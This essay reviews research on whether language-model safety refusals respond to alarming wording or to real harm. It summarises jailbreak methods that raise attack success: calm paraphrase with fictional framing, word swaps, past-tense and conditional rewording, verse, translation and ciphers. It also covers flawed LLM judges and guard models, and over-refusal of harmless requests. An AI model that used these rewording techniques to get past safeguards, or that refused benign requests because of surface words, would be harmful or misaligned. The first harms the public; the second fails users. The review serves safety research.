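# Do trained safety behaviours respond to labelled hazards or to the hazards themselves?

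## What it means for a safety behaviour to respond to a label

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of it, which is called pretraining. Safety training later teaches them to refuse dangerous requests, avoid prejudice and be honest. Researchers disagree about whether safety training teaches a model about harm or about the words and forms that usually come with harm. Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a Python process. "Kill" is an alarming word, but the programmer only wants to stop a program that has hung. Someone else asks, in the flat tone of an engineering exercise, for technical details that would help to build a dangerous device. The wording is not alarming, but the answer could get people hurt. A model that judges requests by their wording will refuse the programmer and help with the device.

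*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a similar case. The researchers gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two versions of a technical question about pyrotechnics that asked for the same information. The model answered the calmer version in full and refused the more alarming one. This is a single hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how often wording changes the response. The question also has innocent uses, since firework displays need the same figures.

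A hazard is the harm that would follow if the model did what someone asks, or what it is inclined to do. A surface cue is a word, phrase or form that often accompanies a hazard but does not itself make anything harmful, like "kill" in the programmer's question. A hazard is labelled if it comes with such a cue, and unlabelled if it doesn't but the model could still infer it from the information it has. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request.

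Some warning signs are more than surface cues. If a user writes that they want to hurt somebody, that changes what the answer will probably be used for, so a refusal based on that statement responds to the hazard. Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model should refuse after a clear statement of harmful intent, even where the policy would otherwise allow the information.

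Developers say they want models to respond to harm, so the dispute is over what training achieves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, lists it as a fault when Claude "misidentifies a request as harmful based on superficial features".

### How training can teach a shortcut

Safety training usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example requests with the answers they want, many of them refusals, and train it to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model or sometimes a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, argue that both steps supervise the model only superficially, because the label or reward attaches to the request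 and the final decision without specifying what would happen in the world if the model complied. Newer methods partly address this objection by having the model reason over a written policy before it answers. OpenAI trained o3 that way, but o3 still responded differently to the two prompts in the pyrotechnics pair.

The underlying problem predates chatbots. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores very well on new pictures with the same layout, but does no better than chance when the shapes change places, because it learned position and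 ignored shape. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so the network had no way to learn from them which rule its makers intended.

The star example also applies to refusals. Suppose the cue and the hazard agree in 990 of 1,000 training requests, meaning that the harmful ones use alarming words and the harmless ones use calm words. A model that refuses based on alarming words alone gets 99% of the requests right, and only the other ten count against it.

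*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why training would lead a model to rely on the cue. It represents a request as X = (C, S), where C is the request's harmful or benign intent and S is the superficial material that correlates with refusals in the training data, including sensitive keywords and the formatting markers that chat software wraps around a message. Neural networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, and S is far simpler than C. Once a model gets nearly all the available reward by relying on S, it makes few errors, so little training signal remains to teach it C.

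Liu and colleagues also followed one reinforcement learning run step by step. Over the first 40 steps, the reward rose sharply and the model's safety came to depend heavily on formatting. From step 40 to step 100, that dependence shrank while over-refusal kept rising. They interpret this as a shift from relying on formatting to relying on keywords. After step 100, the reward stayed near its maximum and the model learned little more. The curves are consistent with this interpretation but don't prove it, because a general drift towards caution would increase over-refusal just as a keyword rule would.

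Outsiders can rarely check how closely a cue correlates with a hazard in a developer's training data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) were able to do so for a related kind of system, guard models, which are classifiers that screen other models' output. They audited a public training set and found 10,651 refusals among the responses to harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". The guard trained on this set had learned the correlation. When the researchers added a stock refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses that were otherwise unchanged, at least one of three such sentences flipped the guard's verdict to "unharmful" in 38% of cases. Three control sentences without a refusal did so in under 1%. Two guards whose training data contained more varied safe responses flipped about 5% of the time, close to their control rates. The guards also differ in other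 ways, so training data may not explain the whole gap. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence available that a safety system can learn a cue because it predicted the label in the training data.

### Alarming or calm, harmful or harmless

Wu and colleagues place each request in a grid according to its semantic risk, meaning how alarming the wording is, and its outcome risk, meaning how much harm an answer could do. The table shows what three idealised models would do in each of the four cells.

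| Request | Model that follows the wording | Model that follows the harm | Model that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording, harmful outcome | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Alarming wording, harmless outcome | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Calm wording, harmful outcome | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Calm wording, harmless outcome | Answers | Answers | Answers |

All three models behave alike when wording and outcome agree. A safety test made up of harmful requests that sound harmful and harmless requests that sound harmless therefore can't distinguish them, even if they score highly. The models differ only in the two rows where wording and outcome disagree, and Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, CB-Bench, to cover those cases.

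The last column describes a model that refuses only when a request contains both a real hazard and a cue that triggers refusal. This model will explain how to kill a Python process, so it looks on an over-refusal test as if it recognises harm. But it will also answer a harmful request that is calmly worded and lacks the cue. A low over-refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that refusals track harm. A high rate is also weak evidence that a model misses hazards, because a model that refused whenever it met either a cue or a hazard would over-refuse badly but still refuse every dangerous request.

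Real models refuse some share of each kind of request rather than following a strict rule. Let r(s, o) be the share a model refuses, where s = 1 if the wording is alarming, o = 1 if the outcome is harmful, and each is 0 otherwise. The difference r(1,1) − r(0,1) measures how much the refusal rate falls when the alarming wording is removed but the harm remains. The difference r(0,1) − r(0,0) measures how much a harmful outcome raises the refusal rate when the wording is not alarming. Both differences can be well above zero in the same model, so it is useful to measure the size of each.

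### Failures that look alike from outside

A model that answers a calmly worded harmful request may not have recognised the hazard, meaning that neither its internal state nor its answer to a direct question marks the request as harmful. Or it may have recognised the hazard and complied anyway. This second failure is possible because models encode harmfulness and refusal along separate directions that researchers can adjust independently, as Zhao and colleagues, cited by Feng and colleagues, found. The first failure calls for training the model to recognise hazards, and the second for strengthening the link between recognition and behaviour.

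Sometimes, though, a request contains nothing harmful to recognise, because a person has split a harmful task into parts that are harmless on their own and handed over only those. *LLM Censorship* (2023), by Glukhov and colleagues, argued early on that no filter can stop this in general, since a filter that checks one permissible piece cannot identify the whole task. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested the idea by pairing a capable model that refuses harmful work with a weaker model that does not. On one task, the pair that improved most succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded much more than 3% of the time. The capable model never produced anything malicious, and Jones and colleagues point out that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm in this way.

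When a harmful task is split into innocent-looking parts across separate conversations, a model's failure to refuse isn't evidence about whether its refusals follow labels or harm. Even a model with flawless judgement of harm would fail, because it sees only part of the task. If all the parts appear in one conversation, the model may have enough information to work out the hazard. If it does, missing the hazard is relevant evidence.

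Real incidents can fall on both sides of this distinction. In November, Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic, the attackers split the work into small, seemingly innocent tasks, withheld its full purpose from the model, and posed as a security firm doing defensive testing. Splitting the work hid the hazard, whereas the false identity was a claim that a model could treat as unreliable.

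### The 2023 account of why safety training fails

Later work most often starts from the explanation of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023). Jailbreaks are reworked requests that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* studied them mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, and a request can bring these aims into conflict. The second is mismatched generalization, which means that safety training covers a narrower range than the model's abilities. Pretraining uses a much larger and more varied body of text, so a model acquires skills that no refusal example covered. When a request calls on one of those skills, the model still has the ability but does not apply the caution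 it learned in safety training.

Wei and colleagues made two observations that bear on labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow harmful requests written in a particular text encoding, but GPT-4, a more capable model, could read the encoding and sometimes complied. Because the added ability had made GPT-4 vulnerable, they concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They also found that Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request presented as role play, but it refused a harmless request presented the same way too. Anthropic seems to have trained the model against harmful role play, and the model appears to have learned to refuse requests because they were role play.

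*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) sets out to test Wei and colleagues' account on compound attacks. The account could be true even if refusals don't follow labels. For example, a model could learn something true about harm that holds only for the kinds of input it trained on. The competing-objectives explanation also fits a model that recognises a hazard but complies because of another objective. Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because they had no access to the models' training data or inner workings.

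### How researchers measure it

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one feature, so that a change in behaviour can be attributed to that feature. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words and 200 harmful counterparts made through small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". OpenAI's pyrotechnics questions are a looser pair because their phrasing differs in several places.

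The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. It means little without the number of attempts allowed. In the main test by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of harmful requests sent unaltered, 94% under the strongest single method, and 100% when a success by any of 28 methods counted. Even a method that works on only 5% of tries would succeed at least once in 28 independent tries about 76% of the time.

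When researchers have thousands of answers to check for harm, they usually use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Röttger and colleagues compared this with scoring by hand. GPT-4 ranked the models in much the same order as the human annotators did but got the rates wrong, finding full refusals in 72.5% of one Llama 2 model's answers to harmful questions where the humans found 97.5%. Wu and colleagues report high agreement between judges and people on a sample of 100 answers. Results are worse on attacked models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between one judge and another, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed close to chance when the attacks or models differed from those used to validate the judges. A large gap between two conditions scored by the same judge is better evidence than any single percentage, provided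 the judge treats both conditions alike, which it may not do if it relies on surface cues itself.

Other methods use the model's internal activations, which are lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. These numbers hold the results of the model's processing so far. A direction is a particular pattern of change across them, and the strength of the refusal direction largely determines whether the model refuses.

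A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. If it works on new examples, the activations contain information about that property, though the model may not use it. A probe can also rely on the same shortcut it is meant to detect. If all the harmful examples in its training data use alarming words, it may be detecting those words rather than harmfulness.

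Researchers use steering to test whether a direction in a model's activations causes a behaviour, by adding or removing the direction and seeing how the behaviour changes. If adding a supposed harmfulness direction makes the model call harmless requests dangerous without making it refuse them, then recognising harm and refusing are at least partly separate inside that model.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, such as an alarming request that it refuses and a calm one that it answers, and copy activations from one run into the other, one piece at a time. If a copied piece turns the answer into a refusal, it carries information that drives the refusal. A well-chosen pair of inputs can show whether that information is about the request's wording or its harm.

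## Harmful requests with the alarming words removed

Researchers usually measure a model's safety by sending it a fixed list of harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that this overstates safety, because the best-known lists are full of alarming wording and models refuse because of that wording. They first examined what the lists contain, then had a language model rewrite the requests in calmer terms and sent both versions to ten models.

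### What the standard test sets contain

AdvBench and HarmBench are public sets of harmful requests that researchers use to test models and to compare attacks on them. Golchin and Wetter examined the most common words and short phrases in the two sets combined. Many are alarming in any setting, like "steal". Others, like "step-by-step" and "without getting caught", look suspicious only next to a harmful aim. They object that people with bad intentions rarely write like this, since even an unskilled criminal knows not to state such intentions openly.

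In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) had a language model grade how openly each of 647 requests stated its aim. The requests came from HarmBench, a similar set called StrongREJECT and a third source. The model graded 335 as blunt, 298 as plain and only 14 as indirect.

AdvBench also contains many near-duplicate requests. Golchin and Wetter turned each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then computed how similar the requests were, with 1 as the maximum. More than 70% of AdvBench requests had a similarity above 0.9 to another request in the set, and more than 11% had one above 0.99. An equally large sample of school maths problems was far more varied. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group with similarity above 0.9, only 207 AdvBench requests remained, while all 200 from HarmBench did. The repetition in AdvBench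 inflates scores because a model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies too, and each refusal counts separately.

The alarming wording is the more serious problem for studying what triggers refusals. Nearly all these requests combine it with a harmful outcome, so we can't use them to tell whether a model responds to the wording or to the harm.

### Ten models, before and after rewriting

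In the second part of the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrote every request, replacing alarming words with neutral or descriptive ones and moving the request from the real world into a game or story. It was instructed to keep the harmful aim and all the relevant details. Golchin and Wetter based the method on AdvBench and HarmBench, then tried it on StrongREJECT, leaving out 25 requests taken from AdvBench. The table gives attack success rates when each request was rewritten only once.

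| Test set | Requests | Mean, original | Highest model, original | Mean, rewritten | Lowest model, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 17.87% | 87.54% | 79.71% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 36.00% | 79.10% | 70.50% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 20.49% | 88.06% | 73.96% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to about 4 of the 207 original AdvBench requests. After the requests were rewritten, GPT-5.1, the grader, rated 172 of Gemini's answers unsafe and judged 171 of those practical enough to count as successes. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the original AdvBench and StrongREJECT requests, but gave them to more than 80% of the rewritten ones. On all three sets, the most resistant model gave harmful answers to the rewritten requests far more often than the least resistant model did to the originals.

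These effects are very large, so the grading needs checking first. GPT-5.1 judged answers to requests it had rewritten itself, and might have overestimated how well its rewrites kept their harmful aim. To guard against this, Golchin and Wetter gave the judge a description of the original request and asked it to grade how harmful the answer was in relation to that request. An answer about something else should therefore have been graded as safe. They also had three human experts grade 100 answers. The judge matched the experts' majority verdict 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, while pairs of experts agreed 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality.

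The agreement figures are less impressive than they look. A majority verdict is easier to match than one person's verdict because it evens out individual quirks. And when most answers are unsafe, a judge can score well by labelling nearly everything unsafe. If the experts rated 85 of the 100 answers unsafe, for instance, a judge that labelled every answer unsafe would agree with them 85% of the time. But grading errors would have to be very large to explain the result. Even if a third of Gemini 3 Pro's 171 successes were mistakes, 114 would remain, compared with 4 before.

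Golchin and Wetter also used different criteria for the two versions. An answer to an original request counted as a success if the judge rated it unsafe. An answer to a rewritten request had to be both unsafe and practical, meaning someone could apply it in the real world. The extra requirement barely lowered the success rate for rewritten requests, because on average between 98% and 100% of unsafe answers met it.

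One reason is that the bar for counting an answer as harmful was low. The judge had instructions to consider every way in which fictional material might transfer to reality, and the lowest passing grade covered answers that need noticeable reworking before anyone could use them. The published rates pool the top three grades, so they include a good deal of such material and don't show how many answers would have helped a criminal as they stood.

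### What else the rewriting changed

Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend largely on alarming cues rather than the underlying harm. Their experiment can't establish this by itself, because the rewriting changed both the words and the setting. The paper has no condition with calm words in a real setting or alarming words in a fictional one. The rewritten examples in the paper are also much longer than the originals, which are mostly one sentence.

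The fictional setting could matter a lot, because safety training has to allow for novelists and game designers, who often ask about crime for harmless reasons. A model that answers a rewritten request may have failed to detect the harm because nothing in the wording signalled it. Or it may have detected the harmful content but wrongly treated it as acceptable because it was presented as fiction. Both failures are dangerous, but only the first supports the idea that refusals depend on labels.

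Some of the phrases that Golchin and Wetter removed, such as "without getting caught", are also real evidence of intent. Removing them doesn't justify answering, since the instructions would be just as dangerous, but the loss of that evidence may account for some of the drop in refusals.

### Changing only the words

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, come closest to testing wording alone. They tested eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, all small by current standards. In each harmful request that a model refused, they replaced the one word that contributed most to the refusal with a near-synonym that has no harmful association. They made no other edits and added no fictional setting. Two LLM judges checked that the request kept its meaning.

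Refusal fell in all eight models, by 8 to 23 percentage points. A single word therefore makes a real difference, though a much smaller one than the 70 or 80 points in *Intent Laundering*. A classifier's measure of the answers' harmfulness rose by at most 0.04, so a fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean a comparable rise in danger. Many of the answers that replaced refusals must have been of little use to a wrongdoer.

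In 23 harmful requests, refusal depended on a whole phrase, such as "without getting caught". Deleting the phrase lowered refusal by 17 to 36 points, more than swapping a word did. Zhang and colleagues accept that the deletion changes the request, so they don't count it as a change of wording alone.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, adding an unrelated alarming word to the end of requests that all eight models had answered. This labels the request as hazardous without making it more harmful. Refusal rose in every model, by 10 to 49 points. The word made one model refuse more even though, in a separate conversation, that model could reliably identify the word that didn't belong. However, in a related test on harmless requests, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. The word may therefore have changed how the model interpreted the request, and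 a model that refuses for that reason has misread the request but is still responding to its content.

For about a quarter of the harmful requests, word swaps were limited because a word such as "bomb" had no synonym without a harmful association. Some hazards are hard to describe without a label, so a refusal rule based on labels will work better for those than for something like fraud, which can be described in plenty of harmless-sounding words.

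### From blunt to indirect

Karne tested larger changes of wording on a bigger model, Google's Gemma-4-31B. Each of the 647 requests appeared in a blunt, a plain and an indirect version, one of which was the original. Karne sampled eight answers to each version and counted it as answered if any of them gave harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the plain ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern but answered more of each kind, with 27, 114 and 482 respectively.

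Softer wording got people the same dangerous help that Gemma refused to give when asked bluntly. To check whether the indirect requests were simply milder, Karne graded the answers against the original requests. Gemma had refused 344 requests in their blunt version but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both found at least one answer harmful. Human annotators were harsher still, with one rating all 198 answers they reviewed as harmful and the other 194 out of 200.

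The biggest jump, from plain to indirect requests, has the same flaw as *Intent Laundering*. The indirect versions could use a story, a hypothetical question or an innocent pretext, so the framing changed as well as the words. Gemma answered 328 more requests in the indirect versions than in the blunt ones. Only the move from blunt to plain avoids the framing problem, and it accounts for 59 of those, or a little under a fifth. We can't tell how much of the rest is due to wording and how much to framing.

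Even the smaller step is hard to interpret. The blunt versions often said that the act was illegal or named the victim, so they contained more evidence of bad intent. Karne asked two annotators to rank 100 sets of three versions by how openly they stated the harm. The first annotator put the indirect version last in 88 sets, but ranked the other two in the intended order in only 38 of those. The second put the indirect version last in 83 sets and ranked the other two as intended in 33 of them. Gemma clearly responded to some difference between the blunt and plain requests, but the annotators didn't consistently perceive it as openness about harm.

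Guard models that screen requests were sensitive to the same changes. Karne set each guard to flag 1% of a large pool of harmless messages and kept that threshold throughout. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. WildGuard's rate fell from 99% to 54%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard changed the least of the four main guards, falling from 76% to 59%.

Karne showed that blunt wording itself affected the verdicts of another guard, Qwen3Guard. Karne measured the average difference between the guard's activations on blunt and indirect requests, then added that difference to its activations while it read an indirect request, without changing the text. The guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%. A difference calculated only from harmless requests, worded bluntly and indirectly, had nearly as large an effect. The guard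 had evidently learned to treat blunt wording as a sign of danger, whether or not the request was dangerous.

### Evidence that refusals survive without trigger words

The results in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) suggest instead that refusals don't depend on a short list of forbidden words. Kwon compared AdvBench requests that contain typical trigger words with ones that don't. A small Qwen model refused 100% of both groups. SmolLM2, another small model with weaker safety training, refused 66% of the requests with trigger words and 59% of those without. If refusals depended on such a list, both models should have refused far fewer of the requests without trigger words.

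This rules out the crudest version of the label theory, but it doesn't contradict Karne. Even without the usual trigger words, the aim of an AdvBench request is usually still obvious, and the request often follows the same sentence pattern as others in the dataset. A model may well have learned that pattern. The Qwen model also refused everything, so a small effect could not have shown up. Together, the two results most likely mean that models respond to how openly harmful a request is as a whole, and that individual words are only one part of that.

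Research on verse fits this reading. Bisconti, Prandi, Pierucci and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, found that models from every family they tested answered harmful requests written in verse more often than those written in prose. This held both for poems written by hand and for 1,200 requests converted automatically. Verse replaces many of the usual words without presenting the request as fiction. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) examined which element of literary rewriting is responsible and found that harmful answers came from the combined effect of many stylistic oddities and word substitutions, rather than from any one of them.

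Zhang and colleagues found that adding a single word suggesting a literary style to harmful requests lowered refusal by about 19 points in one of their models. Words they chose to signal fiction, education or professional authority had no reliable effect. Adding one word is a weak test of what a whole fictional scene would do, so fiction may still explain much of the jump in *Intent Laundering*. But these limited results suggest that just saying a request is fiction isn't enough to weaken refusals, and that an unfamiliar style can weaken them without any mention of fiction.

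### Harm described as an engineering problem

A user can also leave out alarming words by presenting harm as a technical task. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested this on five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters, using 20 scenarios for each of seven kinds of wrongdoing. One version of each scenario asked the model to analyse the harm, and the other asked for help committing it. Bugaud sampled three answers to each version and counted the model as complying if a judge scored the harmful guidance at least 3 out of 5.

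The models complied with 14.7% of requests about human trafficking and 85.7% of requests about designing surveillance systems. Bugaud attributes much of this gap to engineering language. In the areas where the models complied most, requests were phrased in terms of design and architecture, often by someone claiming an official role, while requests in the areas where they complied least tended to name the harm in criminal-law terms.

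The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Bugaud sorted the requests by framing after the experiment, and a single person did the sorting. More importantly, the requests differ in the harm itself. Compliance differed most between requests about exploiting migrant workers (0%) and requests about monitoring employees (84.4%). Employee monitoring is legal in many places and has ordinary uses, so a model with excellent judgement of harm might also treat the two differently. But Mistral Nemo helped with every surveillance request, which such a model surely wouldn't do. Bugaud acknowledges several rival explanations, including the strength of the relevant laws, and proposes removing each kind of framing separately as the next experiment.

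Bugaud also found that models could often describe a harm that they assisted with. In 79% of the surveillance pairs, a model identified the harm well in the analytical version and gave substantial help in the other. But the analytical version indicated that there was a harm to find, so the result shows that the model had the relevant knowledge, but not whether it applied that knowledge unprompted.

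Newer closed models did much better than the open models, which complied with about 42% of the harmful requests on average across the seven areas. GPT-4.1 complied with 12.6%, GPT-5.2 with 9.0%, and three Claude models with between 0.2% and 1.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, complying with roughly one in 60 surveillance requests and none in the other areas. Science fraud and surveillance still had the highest average compliance, so the pattern held, but more weakly.

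Bugaud tested these models through GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding product that adds its own instructions and filters. The low rates therefore describe the whole product, and the models might comply more often without it. Comparing these rates with the 74% that Claude Sonnet 4 reached on the rewritten StrongREJECT requests also doesn't show that the problem has gone away. Bugaud's harmful versions asked for help with wrongdoing fairly directly, and many of them mentioned avoiding detection. A model could refuse nearly all of them and still miss a hazard without those signals. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 are the newest closed models in any of these experiments, but both have successors, so the results don't show how the flagship models of late 2026 respond to calm wording.

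### Other languages and encodings

Translation and encoding remove the familiar words more thoroughly than any paraphrase, but a model that can read the result still has the full meaning. Early chatbots handled both badly. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated AdvBench requests into languages with little text online. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests in at least one of several such languages, and to under 1% in English. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (2024) described a similar weakness for requests in cipher, and Wei and colleagues had earlier found much the same with a text encoding. These figures describe a model from 2023 and shouldn't be taken as estimates for current ones.

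A model can understand a request well enough to answer it and still not refuse it, partly because of a mismatch that Wei and colleagues described: pretraining covers far more languages and formats than safety training does. Timing may matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that alarming words affect refusal through the model's state just before it starts to answer. If a model works out an encoded request only gradually, as it writes, the harmful meaning may not be clear when refusal is most likely. A model that reasons in writing before it answers would have another chance to recognise the harm, provided it decodes the request during that reasoning.

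Obfuscation is weaker evidence for the label theory than it first appears. A calm English paraphrase removes the alarming words but leaves the hazard readable. An encoding can hide both until it is too late to refuse, and a rare language can make the model worse at everything, including judging harm. A model that refuses in English and complies in cipher may be responding to alarming English words, or it may be good at judging harm but not yet able to do so in text it only half understands.

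## Harmful requests in a different grammatical form

Changing the grammar of a harmful request can get a model to answer it, even if the alarming words stay. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found this in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (July 2024) when they turned commands into questions about how people had done the same thing in the past. The models they tested are now old, but later work on grammar and refusal builds on the paper.

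### Questions about the past

The study used JailbreakBench, a public test set of 100 harmful requests covering ten kinds of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each request up to 20 times, and the attack counted as a success if any version got a harmful answer. The table shows attack success rates for five of the models, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
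|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

GPT-4o's rate was already 57% after one past-tense attempt, so the extra attempts explain only part of the rise. The measured rate also depended on the judge. Over 20 attempts, it was 65% with Llama 3 70B as the judge, well below the figure with GPT-4.

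Putting a harmful request in the past tense sometimes changes what is being requested. A request for a defamatory article becomes a question about how people wrote such articles, which can be answered well without defaming anyone. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed this with OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, which sometimes gave general information about writing an article instead of writing one. The change of tense matters much less for technical instructions, because a method that worked a few years ago usually still works.

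The attack nearly always succeeded on hacking and fraud, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in these last three categories contain more telltale words. That would fit the word-swapping experiments, but many of these requests also ask for a piece of writing, and turning them into questions about the past removes that part of the request.

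Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to remove the weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not refuse everything. On the other 50 requests, the attack's success rate over 20 attempts fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training data, and to zero when they made up 5%. But over-refusal, measured on harmless requests about similar topics, rose from 3% to 6% with 2% refusals, 22% with 5%, and 61% with 30%.

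*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) reports a more extreme result with Qwen2.5-7B. Training on past-tense refusals cut the attack's success from 51% to zero, but the model then refused 98.5% of a set of tricky harmless requests, up from 12.9%. This suggests that it learned to refuse nearly everything rather than to recognise harm in the past tense.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think refusal training fails here because its examples contain too few past-tense requests. However, their rewording can't show that tense is responsible, because it turned commands into questions as well as moving them from the present to the past. Either change could have weakened the refusal.

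### Seven rewordings of the same request

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, August 2026) separated the two changes. The researchers took the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on related topics, all of them commands, and had Llama 3.3 70B write seven other versions of each. Three were questions in the present, past and future tense, and a fourth was a question in the passive voice. The others were a statement, a conditional that made the request hypothetical, and a nominalised version, which replaced verbs with nouns ("destroy" became "the destruction of"). The researchers checked samples by hand.

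They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two sizes from each of eight families, and sampled ten answers to each version of a request. A request counted as a success if WildGuard, used here as the judge, classified at least one of the ten answers as harmful compliance. The conditional form had the highest success rate for every model, exceeding the rate for the original commands by between 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three families the larger model had the bigger increase.

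The gap looks wider over ten attempts than it would in a single conversation. For Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model that the researchers studied more closely, putting the request in the conditional added 60 points over ten attempts, but only 24 when the model gave just its most probable answer.

Those single answers also help separate the effect of tense from the effect of asking a question. Gemma-2 2B complied with none of the 100 harmful commands, 11 of the present-tense questions, 17 of the past-tense questions and 24 of the conditionals. Turning a command into a question therefore increased compliance by itself, and the past tense increased it further. The present-tense question is the cleanest comparison because it asks for the same information without making the request historical or hypothetical.

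WildGuard, the judge, probably didn't create the gap. Klerings and colleagues labelled 120 answers by hand and agreed with WildGuard on 110. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard recorded a refusal where the human saw compliance, so its errors mostly undercounted compliance. Karne also found that WildGuard flags indirect requests less often than blunt ones. If it has the same weakness when judging answers, it would miss more harmful answers to the reworded requests than to the commands, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

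### Whether the models still recognised the harm

Klerings and colleagues tested whether models still detect harm when a request's grammar changes. They trained probes on commands only. For each model, they averaged the activations for harmful commands and for harmless ones, then classified each new request by which average its activations were closer to. The probes classified about 70% of requests correctly, regardless of grammatical form. The researchers conclude that the models still detect the harm and that something else must be preventing the refusal.

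An accuracy of 70% is weak support for that conclusion. Harmful and harmless requests were equally common, so guessing would have been right half the time. Each test used about 60 requests, so a typical probe got roughly 42 right and 18 wrong. Accuracy could also stay at 70% in every grammatical form even if the mistakes were on exactly those harmful requests that the model went on to answer. However, the harmless requests were designed to resemble the harmful ones, which makes them hard to tell apart.

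The probe may have been detecting trigger words rather than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data. When they replaced the harmful content of malicious requests with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, the probes still classified between 63% and 92% of the innocent requests as malicious. Wang and colleagues attributed the errors to the probes' reliance on trigger words and the sentence patterns of instructions. In *Mood Matters*, accuracy held up when the sentence patterns changed, so reliance on those patterns can't explain the result. Reliance on trigger words could, because changing the grammar of a request leaves most of its vocabulary in place.

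### Finding a feature for commands

The steering experiment is stronger evidence because it tests cause and effect. It was designed to find a signal for command form early in the model's processing and test whether that signal affects refusal later.

Individual numbers in a model's activations rarely stand for anything recognisable, because the model stores many concepts across the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to untangle these concepts. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc), where σ is a simple nonlinear function. It then rebuilds the original as x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec. Training rewards it for making x̂ close to x while keeping nearly all the strengths in f at zero. Each activation vector becomes a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called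 features, and many of them correspond to a topic or a type of phrase. Another language model writes a label for each feature after reading text that activates it.

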